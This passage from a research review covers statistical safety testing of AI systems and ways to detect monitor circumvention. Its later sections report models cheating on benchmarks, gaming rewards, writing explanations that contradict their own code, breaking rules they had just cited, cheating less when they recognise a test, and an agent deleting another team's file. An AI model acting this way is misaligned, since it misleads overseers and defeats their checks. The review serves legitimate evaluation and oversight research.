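| 4,000 | 10% | −0.26 | Candidate returned |

The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples unless very rare answers cause most of the harm. If one answer in 1,000 scores +1,000 and all others score −0.5, the true average is about +0.5. A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing the harmful answers, and the candidate then passes. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the normality assumption, but it requires scores with known limits and is much stricter. For scores between −10 and 10, it adds 2.15 to the average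 of 100 answers, where the t-test added 0.26.

δ limits how often an unsafe candidate passes the test, not the share of released systems that are unsafe. If 95 of 100 candidates are just over the safety limit, nine or ten of them will pass at δ = 10%, alongside at most five safe ones, so most of the released systems will be unsafe.

Thomas and colleagues tested the design on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. They note that the framework does not cover undesirable behaviour the user never thought of.

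### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to language models in a method called HC-RLHF. It builds on Safe RLHF, which uses human comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below 0, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost will meet that limit.

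HC-RLHF trains the candidate under a deliberately pessimistic version of this constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and

K = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_n/√n

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the size of the safety test, and t_B and t_n are the matching t-values. For B = 32, n = 4,000 and δ = 10%, K is about 0.97, so training aims for an average cost nearly one standard deviation below the limit, while the final test requires a gap of only 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers added the extra margin because training checks many versions of the model against the same data, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

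HC-RLHF was used to train Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. According to the cost model, 97% to 99% of each resulting model's answers were safe. The failure rate was measured by repeating the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, using 1,000 resampled training examples each time and δ = 10%. No run returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% limit, so the result only just supports the guarantee. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment gives no example of the test rejecting a model.

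With LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 prompts for the safety test, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. These results come from one run per setting.

As a check from outside the training process, a language-model judge, gpt-4o-mini, compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts:

| | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
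|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The judge favoured HC-RLHF throughout, but with so few prompts, neither lead in harmlessness is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### A guarantee about the cost model's score

In HC-RLHF, g is the cost model's average output minus τ, so the theorem limits the probability of returning a model whose average cost score is above τ. This guarantee doesn't cover harm to people, since harmful answers that the cost model wrongly gives low scores also pass the test.

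The same cost model scores answers in training and in the test, so using new prompts does not protect against its errors. If training produces harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, those answers lower the average cost on held-out prompts too. A larger safety set then only makes the candidate more likely to pass. The reported failure rate has the same weakness, because the researchers used the cost model to decide which returned models were unsafe.

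The concern is realistic. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that cost models trained on pairwise comparisons, as HC-RLHF's was, respond more to trigger words than to an answer's meaning. The paper's own cost model was trained on absolute safety labels, and its ratings match human judgements about 92% of the time. An 8% disagreement rate would be several times the share of answers that HC-RLHF's cost model rated unsafe, which was 1% to 3%.

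A limit on the average also allows some very harmful answers if the rest have low costs. If 10% of answers have a cost of +8 and the others −1, the average is −0.1, and the candidate passes a test with 4,000 prompts. Scoring each answer as either harmful or harmless would fix this, because the same test would then limit the share of harmful answers.

Fixing the cost model's blind spots requires labels from a source that training has not optimised against, such as human reviewers. These labels are expensive because each candidate model generates its own answers, which makes the labels from one test of little use in the next. Repeating HC-RLHF's safety test with human reviewers would take 4,000 new labels per candidate.

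Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reduce the cost by combining a small set of human labels with a large set of verdicts from a language-model judge. The human labels serve to estimate the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate f. If a share p of answers is unsafe, the judge flags a share

f + (r − f) × p

With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a true unsafe rate of 5% produces a flag rate of 9.25%. The method then lowers the permitted flag rate further to allow for uncertainty in the recall and false-alarm rate.

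How much the judge adds depends on its false alarms. Suppose the limit is 5% unsafe answers at 95% confidence, and the developer has 1,000 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and a judge with 90% recall. Applying the paper's formula gives the unsafe rate at which a system would pass about half the time. A higher figure is better, because it means that the test rejects fewer acceptable systems:

| Evidence | Unsafe rate at which half pass |
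|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.9% |
| With a judge that has 5% false alarms | 3.5% |
| With a judge that has 1% false alarms | 4.2% |
| The same judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 4.6% |

The first judge makes the test worse than using the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a judge helps, and call the loss from having to estimate its error rates the "Oracle Gap". The human labels must also be for the candidate's own answers, because a judge's recall can fall sharply during training, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A correction based on the original model's answers would then be too small.

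### Calibrating a threshold by rank

Unsafe examples are often scarce. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describe a way to set a threshold with only a few dozen of them. One of their systems predicts how nearby cars will move, computes a safety score from the predicted distances, and warns the driver if the score is low.

To calibrate the warning system, the developer collects M past situations that turned out to be unsafe and finds the highest of their scores. The system then warns whenever a new score is no higher than that. The method assumes that a new unsafe situation is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that all orderings of the M + 1 cases are equally likely. The new score is therefore higher than all M earlier ones with probability 1/(M + 1), so the system misses at most 5% of unsafe situations with M = 19 and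 3.2% with M = 30. This limit holds even if the scores predict danger poorly, but the system will then give more false alarms. In many of the researchers' tests, false alarms stayed below 1%.

The conformal guarantee needs far fewer examples than the 59 clean cases required to rule out a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence, because it holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With 19 independent examples, the resulting threshold has a 0.95^19, or 38%, chance of missing more than 5% of unsafe situations. Reducing that chance to below 5% again takes 59 examples.

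Failures may also cluster, because one missed warning during a drive can make another more likely. Luo and colleagues consider the guarantee suitable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

### Why optimisation breaks exchangeability

A system that optimises against a calibrated check no longer produces cases exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose a developer sets a safety filter's threshold at the highest score among 99 unsafe answers. One new unsafe answer has a 1% chance of scoring higher. If the system writes N unsafe drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance becomes

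N / (N + 99)

which is 50% for 99 drafts. This is safety hacking again, and training can find high-scoring answers that no amount of sampling from the original model would be likely to produce.

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions so that a set of plausible answers would include the correct one 90% of the time. They then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The questions stayed the same, but the set now included the correct answer only 74% of the time.

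An attacker can concentrate the loss of coverage on a small share of questions. When Hu and Su applied this pressure only to the 10% of questions on which a pooled group of models was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a developer watching the average might not notice.

A standard fix gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends this for mild changes in the inputs, but its guarantee does not cover test cases that someone chose after seeing the calibration set. Reweighting could not have helped Hu and Su, because the questions had not changed.

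Developers can also recalibrate during training. *C-GRPO* (2026) argues that exchangeability holds separately for each saved version of a model if the calibration and test examples are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee is then valid for the version that the developer calibrated, but it does not cover the versions that training produces before the next calibration. Each round of calibration also needs reliable labels for new outputs.

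### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the fact that a developer knows how the policy has changed. They assume a safe policy π₀, whose average harm is already acceptable, and an optimised policy π that nobody has tested. If π gives an answer five times as often as π₀ does, that answer's recorded harm should count five times. Data from the safe policy can therefore provide an estimate for the new one:

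average harm under π = average over π₀ of [(π/π₀) × harm]

Estimating the harm of many candidate policies this way and choosing the boldest one that looks safe would favour candidates whose harm the data happen to understate. Conformal Policy Control makes the choice part of the calibration. It defines a range of policies between the safe and the optimised one by limiting the ratio between them to β:

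π_β is proportional to min(π, β × π₀)

Here is an invented example with three kinds of answer, of which only C is harmful:

| Answer | Safe policy | β = 2 | β = 10 | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 37% | 29% | 20% |
| B | 28% | 56% | 43% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 7% | 29% | 50% |

A developer who tolerates 10% harmful answers can accept β = 2 but not β = 10. An exploit that the safe policy almost never uses stays rare as long as β is small.

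In practice, the developer doesn't know which answers are harmful and must estimate the risk from calibration data. The method starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance α. The estimate includes one imaginary future case with the worst possible harm and the largest plausible weight. With 99 harmless observations of weight 1 and an imaginary case of weight 10, the estimated risk is 10/109, or about 9%. A small calibration set therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one. After each round of use, the developer adds the new outcomes to the calibration data, weighted to account for the policies that produced them.

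The theorem limits average harm to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible harm and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one calibration case were replaced. For α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the researchers approximated them in the experiments.

One experiment used a small language model to design sequences under constraints that imitate those of protein design. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints without control, but with control the violation rate followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

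A known function determined which sequences were valid, so the model had no flawed safety metric to exploit. If a learned classifier supplied the harm labels, the guarantee would again apply only to the classifier's labels. The guarantee also covers only average harm and assumes the kinds of request the system receives do not change.

### Thresholdout and the reuse of test data

A Seldonian test assumes that the candidate does not depend on the safety data. Developers often break this assumption by testing a system, changing it in response to the result and testing it again on the same data.

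Suppose a developer sees a monitor's exact score on 1,000 held-out cases before making each change. Two tests can produce about a million different pairs of scores, and each pair might lead to a different third monitor, so correcting for three tests is not enough. If the developer instead learns only whether each monitor passed, and stops at the first pass, each new monitor is tested only after all the earlier ones have failed. Only one sequence of monitors is possible, so the ordinary correction for the number of settings still works.

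Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a reused held-out set can overstate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

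The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, lets a developer query the held-out data without seeing it directly. For each query, it compares the training result with the held-out result. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out. With a threshold of 0.04, it would usually return 0.90 for a monitor with a recall of 0.90 in training and 0.88 on the held-out data. If the held-out recall were 0.80, it would return about 0.80.

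Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the theorem's constants are large, so it requires about 5.5 million held-out cases to answer 100 queries to within 0.05 of the true value, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 separate test sets, one for each query, would need only about 166,000 cases in total. At this accuracy, the theorem saves data only with several thousand queries or more.

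Thresholdout worked with far less data in practice. In the random-label experiment, it prevented the overfitting with 10,000 held-out cases, using settings weaker than the proof requires. Its answers were off by up to 0.04, because it returns the training result when the training and held-out results are close.

The theorem concerns sampling error, so it does not protect against a flawed metric. If a cost model omits some kind of harm, Thresholdout will accurately estimate the modelled cost, but the estimate will not include that harm.

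### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels. The mechanism releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01 and a best error rate of 0.20, a team that submits predictions with an error rate of 0.195 would still see 0.20, but with an error rate of 0.18 it would see 0.18. A team can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, so the scores reveal little about the hidden labels.

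An ordinary leaderboard reveals much more than the Ladder does. In one attack, a team submits many random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess scores well on the leaderboard's labels but no better than chance on others. After k submissions scored on n labels, the false improvement is of order √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires about 40,000 labels for 100 submissions, and 50,000 for 1,000, to keep the displayed score within 0.10 of the truth with 95% confidence, using a margin of 0.05.

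This guarantee covers only the best score so far. A safety team could use the Ladder to track its best monitor, but it would not learn how much worse a rejected monitor was. The version that Blum and Hardt recommend for practical use sets its own margin with a significance test, which they describe as mainly heuristic. When they applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed, but little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

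The protection also weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a participant has M accounts, M/ε³ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. By that formula, a company that gave ten cooperating teams separate access to one safety test would need about ten times as much test data for the same assurance.

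## How to tell whether a defence has been circumvented

When a monitor flags fewer answers than it used to, the model may be gaming its metric less often, or the monitor may be missing more of the gaming. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor useful early in training may stop detecting gaming later. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the monitor before concluding from a falling flag rate that the model is gaming less.

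### Correcting the flag rate

Rearranging the formula that Feng and colleagues used for a judge's flag rate gives the true share of gamed answers:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor flags 8% of answers and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate of gaming is 0.03/0.63, or 4.8%, at a recall of 68%. At a recall of 30%, it is 0.03/0.25, or 12%. Wong and colleagues measured roughly these recall values for their hallucination probe before and during training, respectively. A developer who kept using the earlier value would estimate the rate of gaming at less than half its actual level.

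| Flag rate | False-alarm rate | Recall | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 68% | 4.8% |
| 8% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| 7% | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| 7% | 2% | 30% | 18% |

If the first row describes the start of training and the third row the end, the flag rate fell while gaming increased. The last row covers the case where false alarms also fall, because training against a monitor can lower the scores of honest answers too.

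The correction magnifies sampling error. If the 8% comes from 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 7% at a recall of 68%, and 5% to 19% at a recall of 30%. These intervals assume that the developer knows the recall and the false-alarm rate exactly. If the recall equals the false-alarm rate, the flags contain no information about gaming.

### Measures that training has not used

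An independent measure of the true safety criterion can show whether a defence has been circumvented without relying on the monitor. The measure must not have been used to train the model, select a version or choose a threshold. Lane keeping was such a measure for the planners trained on the PDM score. A second judge model is less independent than it looks, because judges tend to miss the same answers.

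A common check in programming is to run held-out tests, which the model never sees. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such tests with a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, using human review as the reference. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added very little. Held-out tests expose a program that only reproduces the expected answers, but not a correct program that the model obtained improperly.

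An independent measure can also be too coarse. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small language model that played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured clues. One version had learned to collect points from a flawed reward based on the clues. It solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. A developer who looked only at the solve rate would have preferred the version that exploited the reward. But its graded score, which gives more credit for faster solutions, was 0.207, down from 0.245, so it must have been solving games more slowly.

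### Evidence from old logs

Running a new model to measure it can be slow or risky, so off-policy evaluation uses an older model's logs instead. Like Conformal Policy Control, it gives more weight to the recorded games that the new model would have been more likely than the old one to play.

If the new model behaves very differently, a few games get nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this. As a share of the recorded games, it is

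(sum of weights)² / (number of games × sum of squared weights)

Ten games with equal weights give a share of 1. If one game has a weight of 9.1 and the other nine have weights of 0.1, the share falls to 0.12, so the ten games provide little more information than one game would.

The Wordle study tested whether a collapse in this share could serve as an alarm for gaming. The share was 0.00 for every gaming model, but it was only 0.03 for the best honest improvement, which was also below the study's threshold for a reliable estimate. The alarm therefore detected a large change in behaviour, whatever the cause. The researcher also tried six diagnostics on gaming and harmless models, matched so that their weights varied by similar amounts, and none was specific to gaming.

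A signal that looked more promising was the share of the new model's moves that the old model would almost never have made. This share was at most 5% for the harmless models, 12% for a model that simply played badly, and 15% to 16% for the gaming models. The researcher calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector. The study did not include a gaming model that kept to familiar moves or an honest one with very different preferences, and either could break the pattern.

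The study used one random seed, a model with half a billion parameters and a list of 156 words. Seven attempts to produce gaming through reinforcement learning failed, so the gaming models learned to imitate a scripted player instead. A developer could still use these signals to decide which new models to prioritise for direct testing.

### Fresh labels on current answers

The correction has to use the monitor's recall on the gaming that the model does now. Rerunning a probe on stored gamed answers can show that the probe has drifted, because it uses the trained model's own activations. The same check is useless for a frozen judge, which gives a stored answer the same score, apart from random variation, however much the model has changed. Either kind of monitor may also detect all the old exploits but miss a new one.

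People therefore have to label a sample of current answers, including answers that the monitor passed. In the example above, with 8% of 10,000 answers flagged and 5% false alarms, they could expect these results:

| | Recall 68% | Recall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed answers in total | 476 | 1,200 |
| Gamed answers in a sample of 200 flagged | 81 | 90 |
| Gamed answers in a sample of 200 unflagged | 3 | 18 |

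The two cases differ clearly in the labels on unflagged answers and hardly at all in the labels on flagged ones. The earlier limits on small samples still apply, so 200 labels can miss a rare but serious exploit.

Reviewers can also miss gaming by a capable model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming some answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations gave different numbers from its code, and the differences mattered, but the explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong until the answers were checked more closely. A labeller who read only the explanations would have wrongly recorded the grader's flags as false alarms.

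### Closing the loophole and scoring again

A developer who knows of a loophole can close it and rerun the same model on the same tasks. If the score stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the loophole. The score stayed the same when Thaman protected the graders in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. If the score falls, the difference is an estimate of how much the loophole added to it.

After a loophole is closed, a score may hold steady because the model has found another one, or fall because the fix also removed legitimate help, so either result can mislead. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this problem with internet access. CAISI decided to run its programming evaluations fully offline. For security evaluations, it still allows agents to install software and visit approved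 sites, because it had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

### Audits of full transcripts

An agent's transcript records its messages and actions, so an auditor can use it to look for gaming that left no trace in the final result. Spot checks are unlikely to find rare cases. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 50 has only a 14% chance of including at least one.

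CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models review them. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three models rated each transcript for known kinds of cheating, with a confidence from 1 to 10. A case counted if the average was at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also discard a case that only one model noticed, since ratings of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

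Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in those results. AISI acknowledges that this claim is limited because reviewers cannot count the cases they missed.

An auditor has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote about it. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

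### Two audits of the same benchmark

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 tasks from Cybench, a collection of security puzzles from past competitions. Each model tried each task once under each of three sets of instructions, the first of which did not mention cheating. The researchers excluded 23 transcripts because one model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

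The audit had four stages. A language model judged each transcript, and then a program searched it for suspicious patterns. The model reviewed any pattern it had not flagged, and a person decided the remaining cases. The researchers added the later stages because the model alone missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111.

Without instructions about cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, had given a figure of 0.3% for the same benchmark. These two percentages have different denominators, and the audits differed in other ways too:

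| | CAISI | Kouremetis and colleagues, no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Existing logs, collected for other purposes | 506 new runs |
| Tasks | 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Models | Older, up to GPT-5 | 22, mostly newer |
| What counted | A solution obtained by cheating | A pass with any sign of cheating |
| Cases | 4 | 78 |
| Share of all runs | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Share of passes | Not given | 37.1% |

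The comparable figures, 0.3% and 15.4% of all runs, differ by a factor of about 50, whereas the headline figures differ by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because Kouremetis and colleagues would count a model that tried to cheat, failed and then solved the task honestly, whereas CAISI would not. But even if cheating produced only a third of the 78 passes, those passes would be about 5% of all runs, some 17 times CAISI's figure.

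The choice of models probably matters more. CAISI found successful cheating only by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest models in its logs. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which is named in both audits, did not cheat successfully in either. The newer agents also had dedicated web tools, which may have given them more opportunities to cheat.

CAISI may also have missed cases in its review. It called its figure a lower bound, warned that its tool could miss cheating, and noted that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues also mention an April 2026 audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). Their own figure of 37.1% is also out of 464, but the April audit counted fewer kinds of behaviour.

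Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already have included instructions that suppressed cheating. Such instructions cannot explain much of the gap with CAISI, which acknowledges that it did not tell models to avoid looking up solutions on this benchmark. Separating the remaining causes would require running both audit methods on the same transcripts, which neither team did.

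The newer audit's own error rate is unknown. The researchers did not test their judge on independently labelled transcripts beforehand, so there are no reliable recall and false-alarm rates to correct their results with. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models audited, and it had the lowest overall rate of cheating (8.7%) among the 21 that cheated. This may be a coincidence, since the pattern search and the human review covered its transcripts too.

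### How far instructions reduced cheating

The second set of instructions told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. The third listed forbidden actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

| | No instructions | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
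| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The last row shows that the instructions did not make the models less capable. Counting every pass that involved cheating as a failure understates what the models could do. Without instructions, they passed 41.5% of tasks in total, or 26.1% when scored this way, but they solved about 35% honestly when told to.

Even under the severe instructions, eight models had at least one pass that involved cheating. One broad category of cheating fell from 161 runs to 25, but another rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases under the severe instructions, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

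Comparisons between individual models need caution, because each model tried each task only once. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23. Claude Opus 4.8's drop from cheating on 15 tasks to cheating on none is well beyond this margin, but most of the smaller changes are not.

AISI ran its own security tasks, which had explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates based on 475 runs per model. Three of the five models also appear in the Cybench audit:

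| | AISI | Cybench, no instructions | Cybench, standard | Cybench, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

AISI's rates fall between the rates with severe instructions and the rates with no instructions. The tasks and definitions differ, but both sets of results suggest that these models still cheat fairly often when a rule forbids it.

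### Planted opportunities to cheat

A developer can also plant a loophole in a task and record whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such loopholes to an existing benchmark of programming and command-line tasks. Using one leaves evidence that a program can check, so the count does not depend on a judge. Recall for planted loopholes is close to 100% and false alarms are rare, so the count does not need correcting for detection errors. It does not measure how often the model uses loopholes that nobody planted.

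The rule that the model is said to have broken must also be clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's model Astra played chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability", and a chess engine was available. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts.

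Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. But Astra never disclosed the engine in its final answers to the original test, which is harder to excuse. The added definition may also have drawn attention to what the test was measuring. Five attempts are enough to show that the wording made a large difference, but not to show why.

### When a model recognises the test

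Planted loopholes are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. In November 2026, peralice took a task with a planted loophole and added one line to its prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |

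The newer model's behaviour changed a great deal, and the older model's hardly at all. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even when the line was absent, in which case 34% would understate how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect one.

If these rates were typical, a benchmark's result would depend heavily on how often the model recognised it as a test. Suppose Fable 5.2 cheats in 7% of runs when it recognises a test and in 34% when it does not. Its overall cheating rate would be 9.7% on a benchmark it recognises in 90% of runs and 20.5% on one it recognises in half of them, so the lower rate would not mean that any defence had worked.

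As a control, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary benchmark task with known flaws but no planted loophole, and the model cheated there too. This fits the idea that it avoids obvious traps more than it avoids cheating, although one task is weak evidence.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for test recognition in the model's internal states, and a judge scores how far that recognition shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which recognition affects a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, outsiders cannot adjust the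 audit results.

Making tests more realistic can make models less likely to recognise them. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, planted opportunities to scheme in Google's real research code. The Gemini models rarely recognised the tests, and they did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged independent action or gave them a hidden goal. Scheming is narrower and more serious than metric gaming, so this result does not show that the models would also avoid ordinary shortcuts.

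A developer can repeat peralice's comparison by running the same tasks with and without a line that announces a test, although peralice found such measurements expensive and tried only one change to the prompt. If the results differ greatly, other test scores may be too low. A small difference does not rule this out, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### What a ranking of models can show

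In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results:

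| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

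The ranking is good evidence of large differences between models, but weaker evidence of small ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, so one badly designed scenario cannot explain its result. But a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Benchmark papers often don't report such uncertainty; Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

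Rankings also depend on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan's definition is broader than metric gaming, since it includes harmful actions that need not involve fooling a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

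Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. A model can still recognise that a scenario is artificial, and the published rates are not corrected for this. A low rate may therefore reflect honest behaviour, recognition of the test or both. The ranking also compares finished models, so it cannot show which of a developer's defences caused a low rate.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that these results also matter for more serious settings. Some support comes from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. However, that research examined what cheating in training leads to, whereas Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks. To learn how a model behaves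 when the stakes are high, a developer would have to test it in high-stakes scenarios realistic enough that the model does not treat them as a test.
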